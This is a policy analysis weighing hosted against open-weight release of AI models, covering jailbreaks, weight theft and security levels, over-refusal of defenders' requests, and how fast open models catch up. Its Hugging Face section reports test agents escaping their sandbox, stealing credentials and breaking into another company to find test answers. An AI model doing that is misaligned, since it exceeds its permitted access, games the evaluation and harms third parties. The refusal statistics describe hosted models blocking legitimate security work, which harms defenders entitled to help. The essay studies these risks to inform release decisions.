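Jailbreaks alone do not change the earlier threshold of 1 in 950 for the odds of a missed danger, because the baseline already assumes that a dangerous hosted model does as much harm as an open one until someone notices.

Late detection changes the threshold only slightly if the danger is noticed within the hosting period. If noticing it takes four months, about as long as the OALABS case may have lasted, hosting first avoids 5,600 units of harm instead of 5,700, and the threshold moves to 1 in 933. If it takes the full six months of hosting, the threshold is 1 in 900. Late detection matters much more if the danger stays hidden for longer than the hosting period.

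The larger effect comes through s, the share of later harm that withdrawal stops. A host that discovers a danger might withdraw the model, or might keep serving it behind patched safeguards. If q is the chance that it withdraws the model completely, and g is the share of harm that patches stop when it does not, then

s = q + (1 − q)·g

Suppose a host would withdraw only one dangerous model in five, and its patches would otherwise stop 40% of the harm. Then s is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52. With s rounded to 0.5, the threshold becomes

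6 / (0.5 × 100 × 57) = 6/2,850 = **1/475**

Even with such a reluctant host, the threshold is only twice as lenient as the baseline. It would loosen to 1 in 95 only if the host almost never withdrew a dangerous model and its patches hardly worked.

Some harm continues even if the developer withdraws the model quickly, because users keep what the model has given them. How much this lowers s depends on the type of danger. The attacker in the Talos logs who was building a traffic-flooding tool understood little about programming and kept needing the model to fix the tool, so losing access would have been a serious setback. A complete design for a biological weapon, however, would be just as useful after the model was withdrawn.

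The critics' case is strongest for dangers like that, because a host has to block the first harmful answer. For this reason, Anthropic accepted a heavy burden on honest users when it launched Fable 5. It redirected most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary research questions, to the older Opus 4.8.

The calculation so far also gives hosting no credit for attacks that safeguards prevent or logging deters. Let r be the harm that a dangerous hosted model does each month, as a share of what it would do with open weights. The harm that hosting first avoids is then

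h·[T − r·(d + (1 − s)·(T − d))]

which is the earlier formula when r is 1. The table shows how the threshold changes with r and s, keeping the other baseline values.

| Situation | r | s | Publish now only if the odds of danger are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards prevent nothing, withdrawal stops all later harm | 1 | 1 | 1 in 950 |
| Safeguards prevent nothing, withdrawal stops half | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 475 |
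| Safeguards and deterrence halve the harm, withdrawal stops half the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 1 in 740 |
| Safeguards and deterrence halve the harm, the host never acts | 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 500 |
| Safeguards prevent nothing, the host never acts | 1 | 0 | No threshold, because hosting avoids no harm |

The case for hosting first fails because of jailbreaks only in the last row, where safeguards are useless and the host does nothing after discovering the danger. If safeguards and the fear of exposure prevent even half the harm, the threshold is still 1 in 500 for a host that never withdraws anything.

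The value of r is uncertain and probably varies with the attacker. It may have been close to 1 for the OALABS attacker, whom the safeguards on older models barely hindered, and it should be lower for a novice facing Fable 5's classifiers. Hosts could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many harmful requests they block, how many accounts they ban and how often the same people return. Those figures would still leave out anyone whom logging deterred from ever trying a hosted model.

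## How much does the risk of weight theft change?

After a jailbreak, the host can still withdraw the model because the weights remain on its servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and the host can't withdraw that copy. If the thief posts the weights online, the release is as irreversible as if the developer had published them. Critics conclude that withholding weights may only postpone an irreversible release.

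Besides the weights and the hardware to run them, a thief needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. The US research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

### Leaks so far

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model, to researchers it approved case by case. The next month, CyberScoop reported that someone had posted a link to download the model on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly through torrents, a form of file sharing with no central server to shut down.

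In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a leaked Mistral model and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND says that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly at least once, and arguably twice, citing LLaMA and Miqu. Llama 3.1 405B also reportedly leaked in July 2024, about a day before Meta published the weights.

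LLaMA and Miqu both seem to have leaked through outsiders to whom their developers had given copies. These leaks are therefore better evidence about the danger of sharing weights with selected partners than about the danger of hosted deployment, where customers never receive the weights.

There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing a leading developer's most advanced weights in 2025 or 2026. The known incidents involved leaked documents and unauthorized access. In March 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) described leaked documents about Mythos, which only early customers could use at the time. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights,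 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off their access the day it found out, which would have been impossible if they had copied the weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their leading models' weights private since the start of 2023, about 12 developer-years in total, without a known public leak. A leak to the general public is hard to miss, so this record gives some idea of how often such leaks happen. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one leak every four developer-years. The record is weak evidence about secret theft, however. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

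### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. RAND then defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
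| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
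| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ partly in the number of operations they concern. The states in the SL4 category can run more than 100 a year, while SL5 concerns the handful that the most capable states treat as priorities. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

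The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any estimate of how likely a leading state is to steal the weights therefore rests mostly on judgement.

### Where developers stand

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it protects the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. This claim excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

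The company's controls include requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The speed limit works because the files are large. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks, which would give the security team time to notice.

Anthropic's stated protection makes an exception for insiders, whom RAND's SL3 includes, so it falls somewhat short of that level. AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of AI companies, considers the exception dubious because an outsider who can hack an insider's account gains the same access. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security standards, estimates that most leading developers are between SL2 and SL3 and a few have started on SL4. Developers do not publish their levels, so this is an informed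 guess.

Anthropic said in its next risk report that no leading developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences, so its claim is better evidence about its own security than about theirs.

Defences have since improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after Anthropic judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

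Attackers are improving too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that in July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The motive for theft may also be growing. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a US government warning that six firms based in China had used distillation to copy abilities from American models. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as hosts block such copying. The leak rate of the past four years may therefore be a poor guide to the next four, especially for the most dangerous models, which are also the most worth stealing.

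### Secret theft and public leaks

Developers are least able to stop theft by states, and a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Publishing the weights would give its rivals the same capability and reveal the theft. The state could use the model for espionage, cyberattacks, weapons research or surveillance of its own citizens. It has much less reason to help a lone extremist build a biological weapon.

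A public leak closely resembles open release in that everyone can get the model, including criminals and extremists but also researchers and people defending computer networks. The benefits are probably smaller than those of an official release, because the developer has not prepared anyone for the model's arrival and businesses may hesitate to build products on a stolen model, though criminals are unlikely to be deterred by the theft.

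Secret theft can still be worse than open release for some dangers. In its position statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its military. A state could use a stolen model in the same way. If the developer published the weights, that state would have them anyway, but so would the countries it might attack. If the state instead steals a withheld model, most of those countries may not have it, and perhaps won't know that they need to prepare.

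Weights stolen in secret can also leak to the public later, because the thief has to protect them too. A state's hacking unit may guard them better than a company would, but they can then leak from two places instead of one.

### Adding leaks to the release calculation

The release calculation already has a place for theft in s, the share of later harm that withdrawing a dangerous model stops. Suppose withdrawal stops all further harm until the weights leak publicly, and none after that. If leaks happen at a constant monthly rate k, the chance that the weights are still private t months after withdrawal is e^(−kt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging that chance over the remaining T−d months gives

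**s = (1 − e^(−k(T−d))) / (k(T−d))**

A 10% chance of a leak each year corresponds to a k of about 0.0088. At the baseline, T−d is 57 months, so k(T−d) is about 0.50 and s is 0.394/0.50, or about 0.79. This moves the threshold for publishing now from 1 in 950 to about 1 in 750.

| Yearly chance of a public leak | s | Publish now only if the odds of danger are below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | About 1 in 930 |
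| 10% | 0.79 | About 1 in 750 |
| 30% | 0.48 | About 1 in 460 |
| 50% | 0.29 | About 1 in 280 |
| 88% | 0.10 | About 1 in 95 |

Low rates of theft change the threshold only modestly because a leak usually comes late, after withdrawal has prevented months or years of harm. For theft alone to loosen the threshold tenfold, to 1 in 95, a withdrawn model would have to leak within six months on average. The highest rate that fits the record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is one leak every four developer-years, or a yearly chance of about 22%, which would put the threshold near 1 in 555.

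Weight theft, like jailbreaks, weakens the protection that hosting provides. The reluctant host considered earlier stopped about half of the later harm through withdrawals and patches (s = 0.5). A 10% yearly chance of a leak reduces s to about 0.39, which makes the threshold about 1 in 375.

The formula assumes that the harm ends on a fixed date, perhaps because defenders will have repaired the weaknesses that the model exploits, but some dangers may not expire. If a leak in the fourth year did as much harm as one in the first month, delaying a leak would have no benefit, and only the chance of avoiding one altogether would matter. With a 10% risk of a leak each year, the chance of avoiding one for 57 months is about 61%, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 575. Over several decades, the chance of avoiding a leak falls towards zero. The critics are therefore right that hosting only postpones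 the harm from a danger that never expires, unless the developer destroys the weights or protects them much better.

A secret theft needs a different calculation. Let v be the harm the thief does each month, as a share of the monthly harm an open release would do. Even if a state steals the weights on the first day, withdrawal stops the harm that everyone else would have done, so s is 1 − v. If the thief accounts for a fifth of the harm, s is 0.8 and the threshold is 1 in 760. For the threshold to reach 1 in 95, the thief would have to account for nine-tenths of the harm. That is implausible for a model whose main danger is helping novices make weapons, but quite possible for one whose main danger is military. If exclusive possession let the thief do more harm than an open release would, v would be above 1 and hosting the model first would do more harm than publishing it.

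### Better security as a reply

Supporters of the irreversibility argument can reply that a risk of theft is a reason to protect the weights better, since publishing them would make a possible leak certain. This reasoning is sound, but the reply only helps if better protection is achievable.

A developer can avoid much of the risk of weight theft once it has withdrawn a model. RAND points out that commercial models are hard to isolate because customers need constant online access. A withdrawn model has no customers, so the developer can delete the weights or move them to a machine with no network connection. The main remaining risk is that someone has already copied them. If the yearly chance of a public leak is 10%, the chance of one during the three months before withdrawal is 2.6%. If no leak can happen afterwards, the threshold is about 1 in 925. Even with a 50% yearly chance, the threshold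 is about 1 in 800.

This remedy has to reach every copy, including backups and copies held by cloud partners. It also doesn't prevent the theft of a dangerous model that the host keeps in service with patched safeguards. The risk of theft therefore strengthens the case for fully withdrawing a dangerous model.

Against the most capable states, the reply still depends largely on security that has yet to be developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is only a preliminary draft of what Security Level 5 (SL5) would require, and it leaves open questions about network security, personnel and cryptography. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the US think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that IFP does not expect companies to get there alone.

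Competition makes the work harder because strict isolation slows research, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that does not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's revised safety policy, notes that the company now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, while keeping its existing protections. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. The six-week training delay it announced in November shows that a company will sometimes slow down anyway, though rebuilding its systems to SL5 would demand much more.

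Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a state could still steal the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation. A state with enough chips and data could use it to train a comparable model of its own without stealing the weights.

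## Are the benefits of open release just as permanent?

Critics can accept that publication is permanent but reply that many of the losses from withholding a model are permanent too. Suppose attackers steal a company's data, and the company could have stopped them with a model whose weights the developer was still withholding. Releasing the weights six months later does not undo the theft. On this view, both choices are irreversible, so irreversibility is no reason to demand stricter evidence for release than for withholding.

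### Losses on both sides

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The word needs a narrower meaning to be useful in a decision. Sunstein takes one from environmental economics, the loss of flexibility when the future is uncertain, which is the idea behind option value. By that measure publishing and waiting differ, because only a developer who waits can still choose the other option. But people permanently lose whatever they could have done with the weights only during the delay.

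Economists who study the timing of environmental policy face a similar problem. Making power stations install filters early may prevent lasting pollution, but waiting avoids a cost that the owners cannot recover if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the economic effect, which favors waiting, is often larger. That finding does not carry over to AI models, where the costs and dangers are quite different, but it does show that knowing both losses are permanent does not settle which is larger.

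Waiting only delays most benefits of openness. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after announcing the model. A law firm that wanted to adapt the model to its own contracts would lose two weeks of use but could then use it permanently. The release calculation already counts this loss as xw, the monthly gain from openness multiplied by the months of waiting.

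Some benefits of open release last because nobody can revoke access to a downloaded copy. A business can build on the model without fearing that the host will change or withdraw it, though criminals have the same security. Openness may also spread power beyond a few companies. These benefits start whenever the developer publishes, so they are a strong reason to publish eventually but a weaker reason to publish now. People lose them altogether only if the model stays closed for good, for example after a false alarm.

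The objection therefore depends mainly on benefits with a deadline, such as stopping an attack or finishing a study before a decision is due. Network defenders and AI safety researchers have the best claims to such benefits.

### The Hugging Face incident

Critics most often cite the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. The prototype did most of what followed. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

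The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, from 8 July agents got online by exploiting a flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. OpenAI (2026) says the models inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break in and look for them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion from the victim's side. When the company's systems processed a malicious dataset, it ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected more credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the break-in through its monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from routine activity. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised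 machines and replaced the affected credentials.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

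To investigate, Hugging Face wanted AI models to work through the attackers' logs, reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried hosted models, but the logs contained real attack commands, and the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so such refusals were foreseeable.

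The investigators switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attackers' data or the credentials in it left Hugging Face's systems. According to the later timeline, open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

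Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the episode clearly shows how open models make cyber defence easier. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Both are right that an open-weight model did urgent work that the hosted models could not be used for. The attack is poor evidence about the dangers of open or hosted release, because it came from an unreleased research model and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

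It is less clear how much Hugging Face would have lost without GLM-5.2. The model sped up the investigation, but the company's own monitoring had already detected the break-in. A few days' delay in finding out which credentials to replace could have done lasting damage if the intruders had planned to sell data or return later, but these agents were looking for the answers to a test.

The dates support the critics. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face needed it. If Z.ai had hosted the model for six months before releasing the weights, as in the baseline calculation, the investigators could not have run it themselves in July. They would still have had older open-weight models, so the permanent loss from waiting would have been the extra work GLM-5.2 saved compared with the best of those. That could be several days or almost nothing.

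One incident also cannot show how often safeguards obstruct defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software.

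Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention and tried the same tasks again, refusals fell to 13.7%. This may be because attackers often falsely claim authorisation, so models learn to treat such claims as suspicious.

Campbell and colleagues tested two hosted models and one with open weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. Open-weight models can still refuse, but a defender can fine-tune the refusals away. The study counted vague answers as refusals and tested models from 2024, so it shows that the problem predates the Hugging Face incident but not how common refusals are with current safeguards. None of the three models refused log analysis,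 the task that hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face. The difference is probably that Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack code.

### Would vetted access have done as well?

Hosts can reduce this problem by relaxing their safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described such a programme two months before the break-in. Approved defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malicious software or work out what a compiled program does, which is close to what Hugging Face needed. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the incident.

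Anthropic offers something similar through its *Cyber Verification Program*, and it also shares its strongest cybersecurity model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The October 2026 version of the program lists incident response and malware analysis among the permitted uses for its basic level of access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this level within two days. Although that is quick for vetting, it is slow during a break-in, since the whole campaign against Hugging Face lasted less than five days.

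A defender who joins in advance avoids that delay, but some disadvantages remain. Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse some requests. Anthropic also normally requires them to let it retain their data, and even users with an exemption have to send their material to someone else's servers. That may be unacceptable to an investigator whose logs contain working passwords.

A host or a government can also take hosted access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the US government's June order showed that a host may be unable to keep serving defenders even if it wants to. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the restrictions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, ten days before the agents got into Hugging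 Face's production systems. If the break-in had happened in late June, no defender, vetted or not, could have used Fable 5.

SANS, a security training institute, says almost all defenders are outside vetted access programmes. Rob T. Lee, its former chief of research, wrote on the SANS website that "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." SANS has some interest in this advice, because it sells a course on using local models in investigations. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia, who wrote the course, still recommends choosing between local and hosted models case by case, and says hosted models are usually the best available.

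If Hugging Face had arranged vetted access beforehand, a hosted model could probably have done most of the log analysis, though this would have meant sending sensitive data to the host. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

Following that advice requires a good open-weight model, though not necessarily the newest one. If a developer hosts each new model for six months before releasing its weights, defenders can still use its previous releases, provided those are good enough to deal with current attacks. The developer could also give selected defenders the weights early, but LLaMA and Miqu both seem to have leaked after their developers shared them with selected recipients.

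### Safety research and Greenblatt's estimate

Researchers can study much of a model's behaviour by sending it requests and reading the answers, but some research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from the calculations inside it, so they have to record the intermediate values (activations) and sometimes change them, which hosts rarely allow. Studies of how easily fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, or of what a model does without any refusal training, also need more freedom than hosts usually give their customers.

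Open weights also help with replication. Anyone who keeps a copy of Llama-3.3-70B can repeat the Llama part of Campbell and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the Claude 3.5 Sonnet part depends on Anthropic still offering a model from 2024. Delaying a release does little harm to replication, since researchers can check a result whenever the weights come out. Delay causes a permanent loss when a study that could have prevented a disaster or changed a decision comes too late.

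In June 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt weighed this kind of benefit against expected deaths in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could do this. Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 people a year, averaged over the possible outcomes.

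Almost all of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thinks open release would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching his figure of 100,000 would take either an increase closer to 0.3 points or some allowance for pandemics worse than COVID-19, and he does describe the possible harm as heavy-tailed.

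The estimate compares open release with a world in which nobody publishes such weights and hosted models have good safeguards against this use. If people could easily jailbreak a hosted model to get the same help, open release would add fewer deaths. Greenblatt says the number also depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. He thinks much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

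Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that releasing the weights adds that much ordinary economic benefit over hosting the same models. On those grounds alone, he would consider the releases harmful.

He nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights could reduce a much larger danger. He puts the probability of AI takeover, in which humans lose control to AI systems, at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the leading companies work on preventing takeover, and they make society more aware of what AI can do. They also help outsiders make AI generally more capable, which he thinks is probably bad.

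By his numbers, even a tiny reduction in that danger would be enough. In a world of about eight billion people, an expected toll of 20% is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open releases would have to reduce that by only one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 people. If the expected toll were 1%, the reduction would have to be one part in 800. Nobody can measure effects this small, and open weights also speed up AI development, so releasing them could increase the danger instead. As in Weitzman's work on climate change, extreme outcomes dominate the calculation, but here they count in favour of release.

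Greenblatt does not advocate such releases. He describes them as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thinks a company that published such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. But he thinks people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against the releases, because he considers them probably beneficial on balance and the political fight would have significant downsides.

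His conclusion holds only within a range of capability. He expects open release to be harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy themselves and operate independently. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Claude Opus 4, so anyone applying his argument to them first has to show that they are still within that range.

The research benefit is also questionable. A commenter on Greenblatt's post looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two of the most capable open models at the time, and found little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). If that is typical, developers could publish only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep most of the research benefit. The commenter adds that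 filtering virology out of the training data is cheaper for a small model.

Other commenters reply that researchers do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and will probably move to larger ones. These are impressions from mid-2025, and there appears to be no published count of how often safety researchers used the largest open models in 2025 or 2026. Even a low count would not prove that large models are unimportant, because researchers may avoid them as too expensive to run, and some problems, such as a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, may be hard to study in small ones. Companies could meet part of the need by giving outside researchers deeper access to hosted models, and Greenblatt says such access would make open weights substantially less valuable.

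### How large a lasting benefit would have to be

The release calculation can include these losses. Let L be the benefit that people permanently lose when a safe model stays closed during the waiting period. Publishing now is then better only if

**p/(1−p) < (xw + L) / [s·h·(T−d)]**

where p/(1−p) is the odds of a missed danger, as before. Since a unit is one month's gain from openness, setting L at 30 units assumes that six months of waiting destroys as much value as two and a half years of ordinary openness would create. With the other baseline values, the threshold becomes

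(6 + 30) / 5,700 = 36/5,700 = **about 1/160**

This is six times as lenient as the original 1 in 950, but the developer still needs good reason to believe that the chance of a missed danger is about 0.6% or less.

| Benefit permanently lost by waiting (L) | Equivalent in ordinary openness | Publish now only if the odds of danger are below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 in 950 |
| 6 | 6 months | 1 in 475 |
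| 30 | 2.5 years | About 1 in 160 |
| 54 | 4.5 years | 1 in 95 |
| 564 | 47 years | 1 in 10 |

L should exclude anything people could have obtained another way, just as h excludes harm that would have happened without the release. For Hugging Face, L would cover only what GLM-5.2 could do that older open-weight models and vetted access could not. For safety researchers, it would cover only studies that needed this model's weights and could not wait.

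Critics are often right that the benefits are just as permanent, but the formula depends on how large the losses are. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in faster, but that benefit is tiny compared with the harm of a pandemic. Many such cases could add up to a large L, particularly if attacks become more frequent and hosts keep blocking defenders. Greenblatt's estimate could make L enormous, but only for someone who accepts his view of takeover and believes that the model's weights would reduce that risk within the months of waiting.

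A large L is also a reason to try shortening the wait before abandoning it. Suppose the 30 units build up evenly at five a month. In the baseline, someone notices a danger after three months, so hosting the model for three months prevents just as much harm as hosting it for six. The shorter wait also halves the total loss from waiting, from 36 units to 18, and the threshold becomes about 1 in 320. If a developer found the same dangers in two weeks of intensive testing, the loss would be about three units and the threshold would fall to roughly 1 in 2,000.

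## How soon do rivals match a withheld capability?

Hosting a model before releasing it openly achieves much less once a rival publishes one with the same capabilities. A June 2026 newsletter on Lawfare, a US site about law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

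The strength of this objection depends on the catch-up time, the number of months between a closed model showing a capability and an open-weight model matching it. The most careful measurements are of hacking ability.

### Measured catch-up times

The UK AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in July 2026. It gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws in software, working out what a compiled program does and breaking cryptography. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The institute matched each open model with the closed model whose results were most similar and counted the months between their release dates.

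GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested GLM-5.2 on the 32-step attack described earlier, which targets a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over the network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

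Together, these results give a catch-up time of 4 to 7 months. The institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 gave 6 to 10 months. The institute trusts the simulated attacks less than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. It may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

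The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests and reached similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. The assessment puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a gap of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six months.

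These figures show how long open-weight models took to match last winter's closed models, but they are a weaker guide to what came next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK institute had ever recorded. The institute warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. That month, AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the best open-weight models would soon fall further behind in overall ability. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he put the usual delay at 6 to 18 months.

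The next major open-weight model seemed to support his view. In July, the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test measures how far a model gets towards an exploit, code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

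### Why equal scores can overstate equal ability

The reliability of an estimate of how long rivals take to catch up depends on the tests used. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show how much the choice of test can affect the estimate.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
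| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing reported software bugs | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for Chrome | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Both models answer almost everything correctly on the mathematics and science tests, so the scores don't measure how much better one of them is. The gap appears on harder tasks and is also wide on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it. Z.ai had said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

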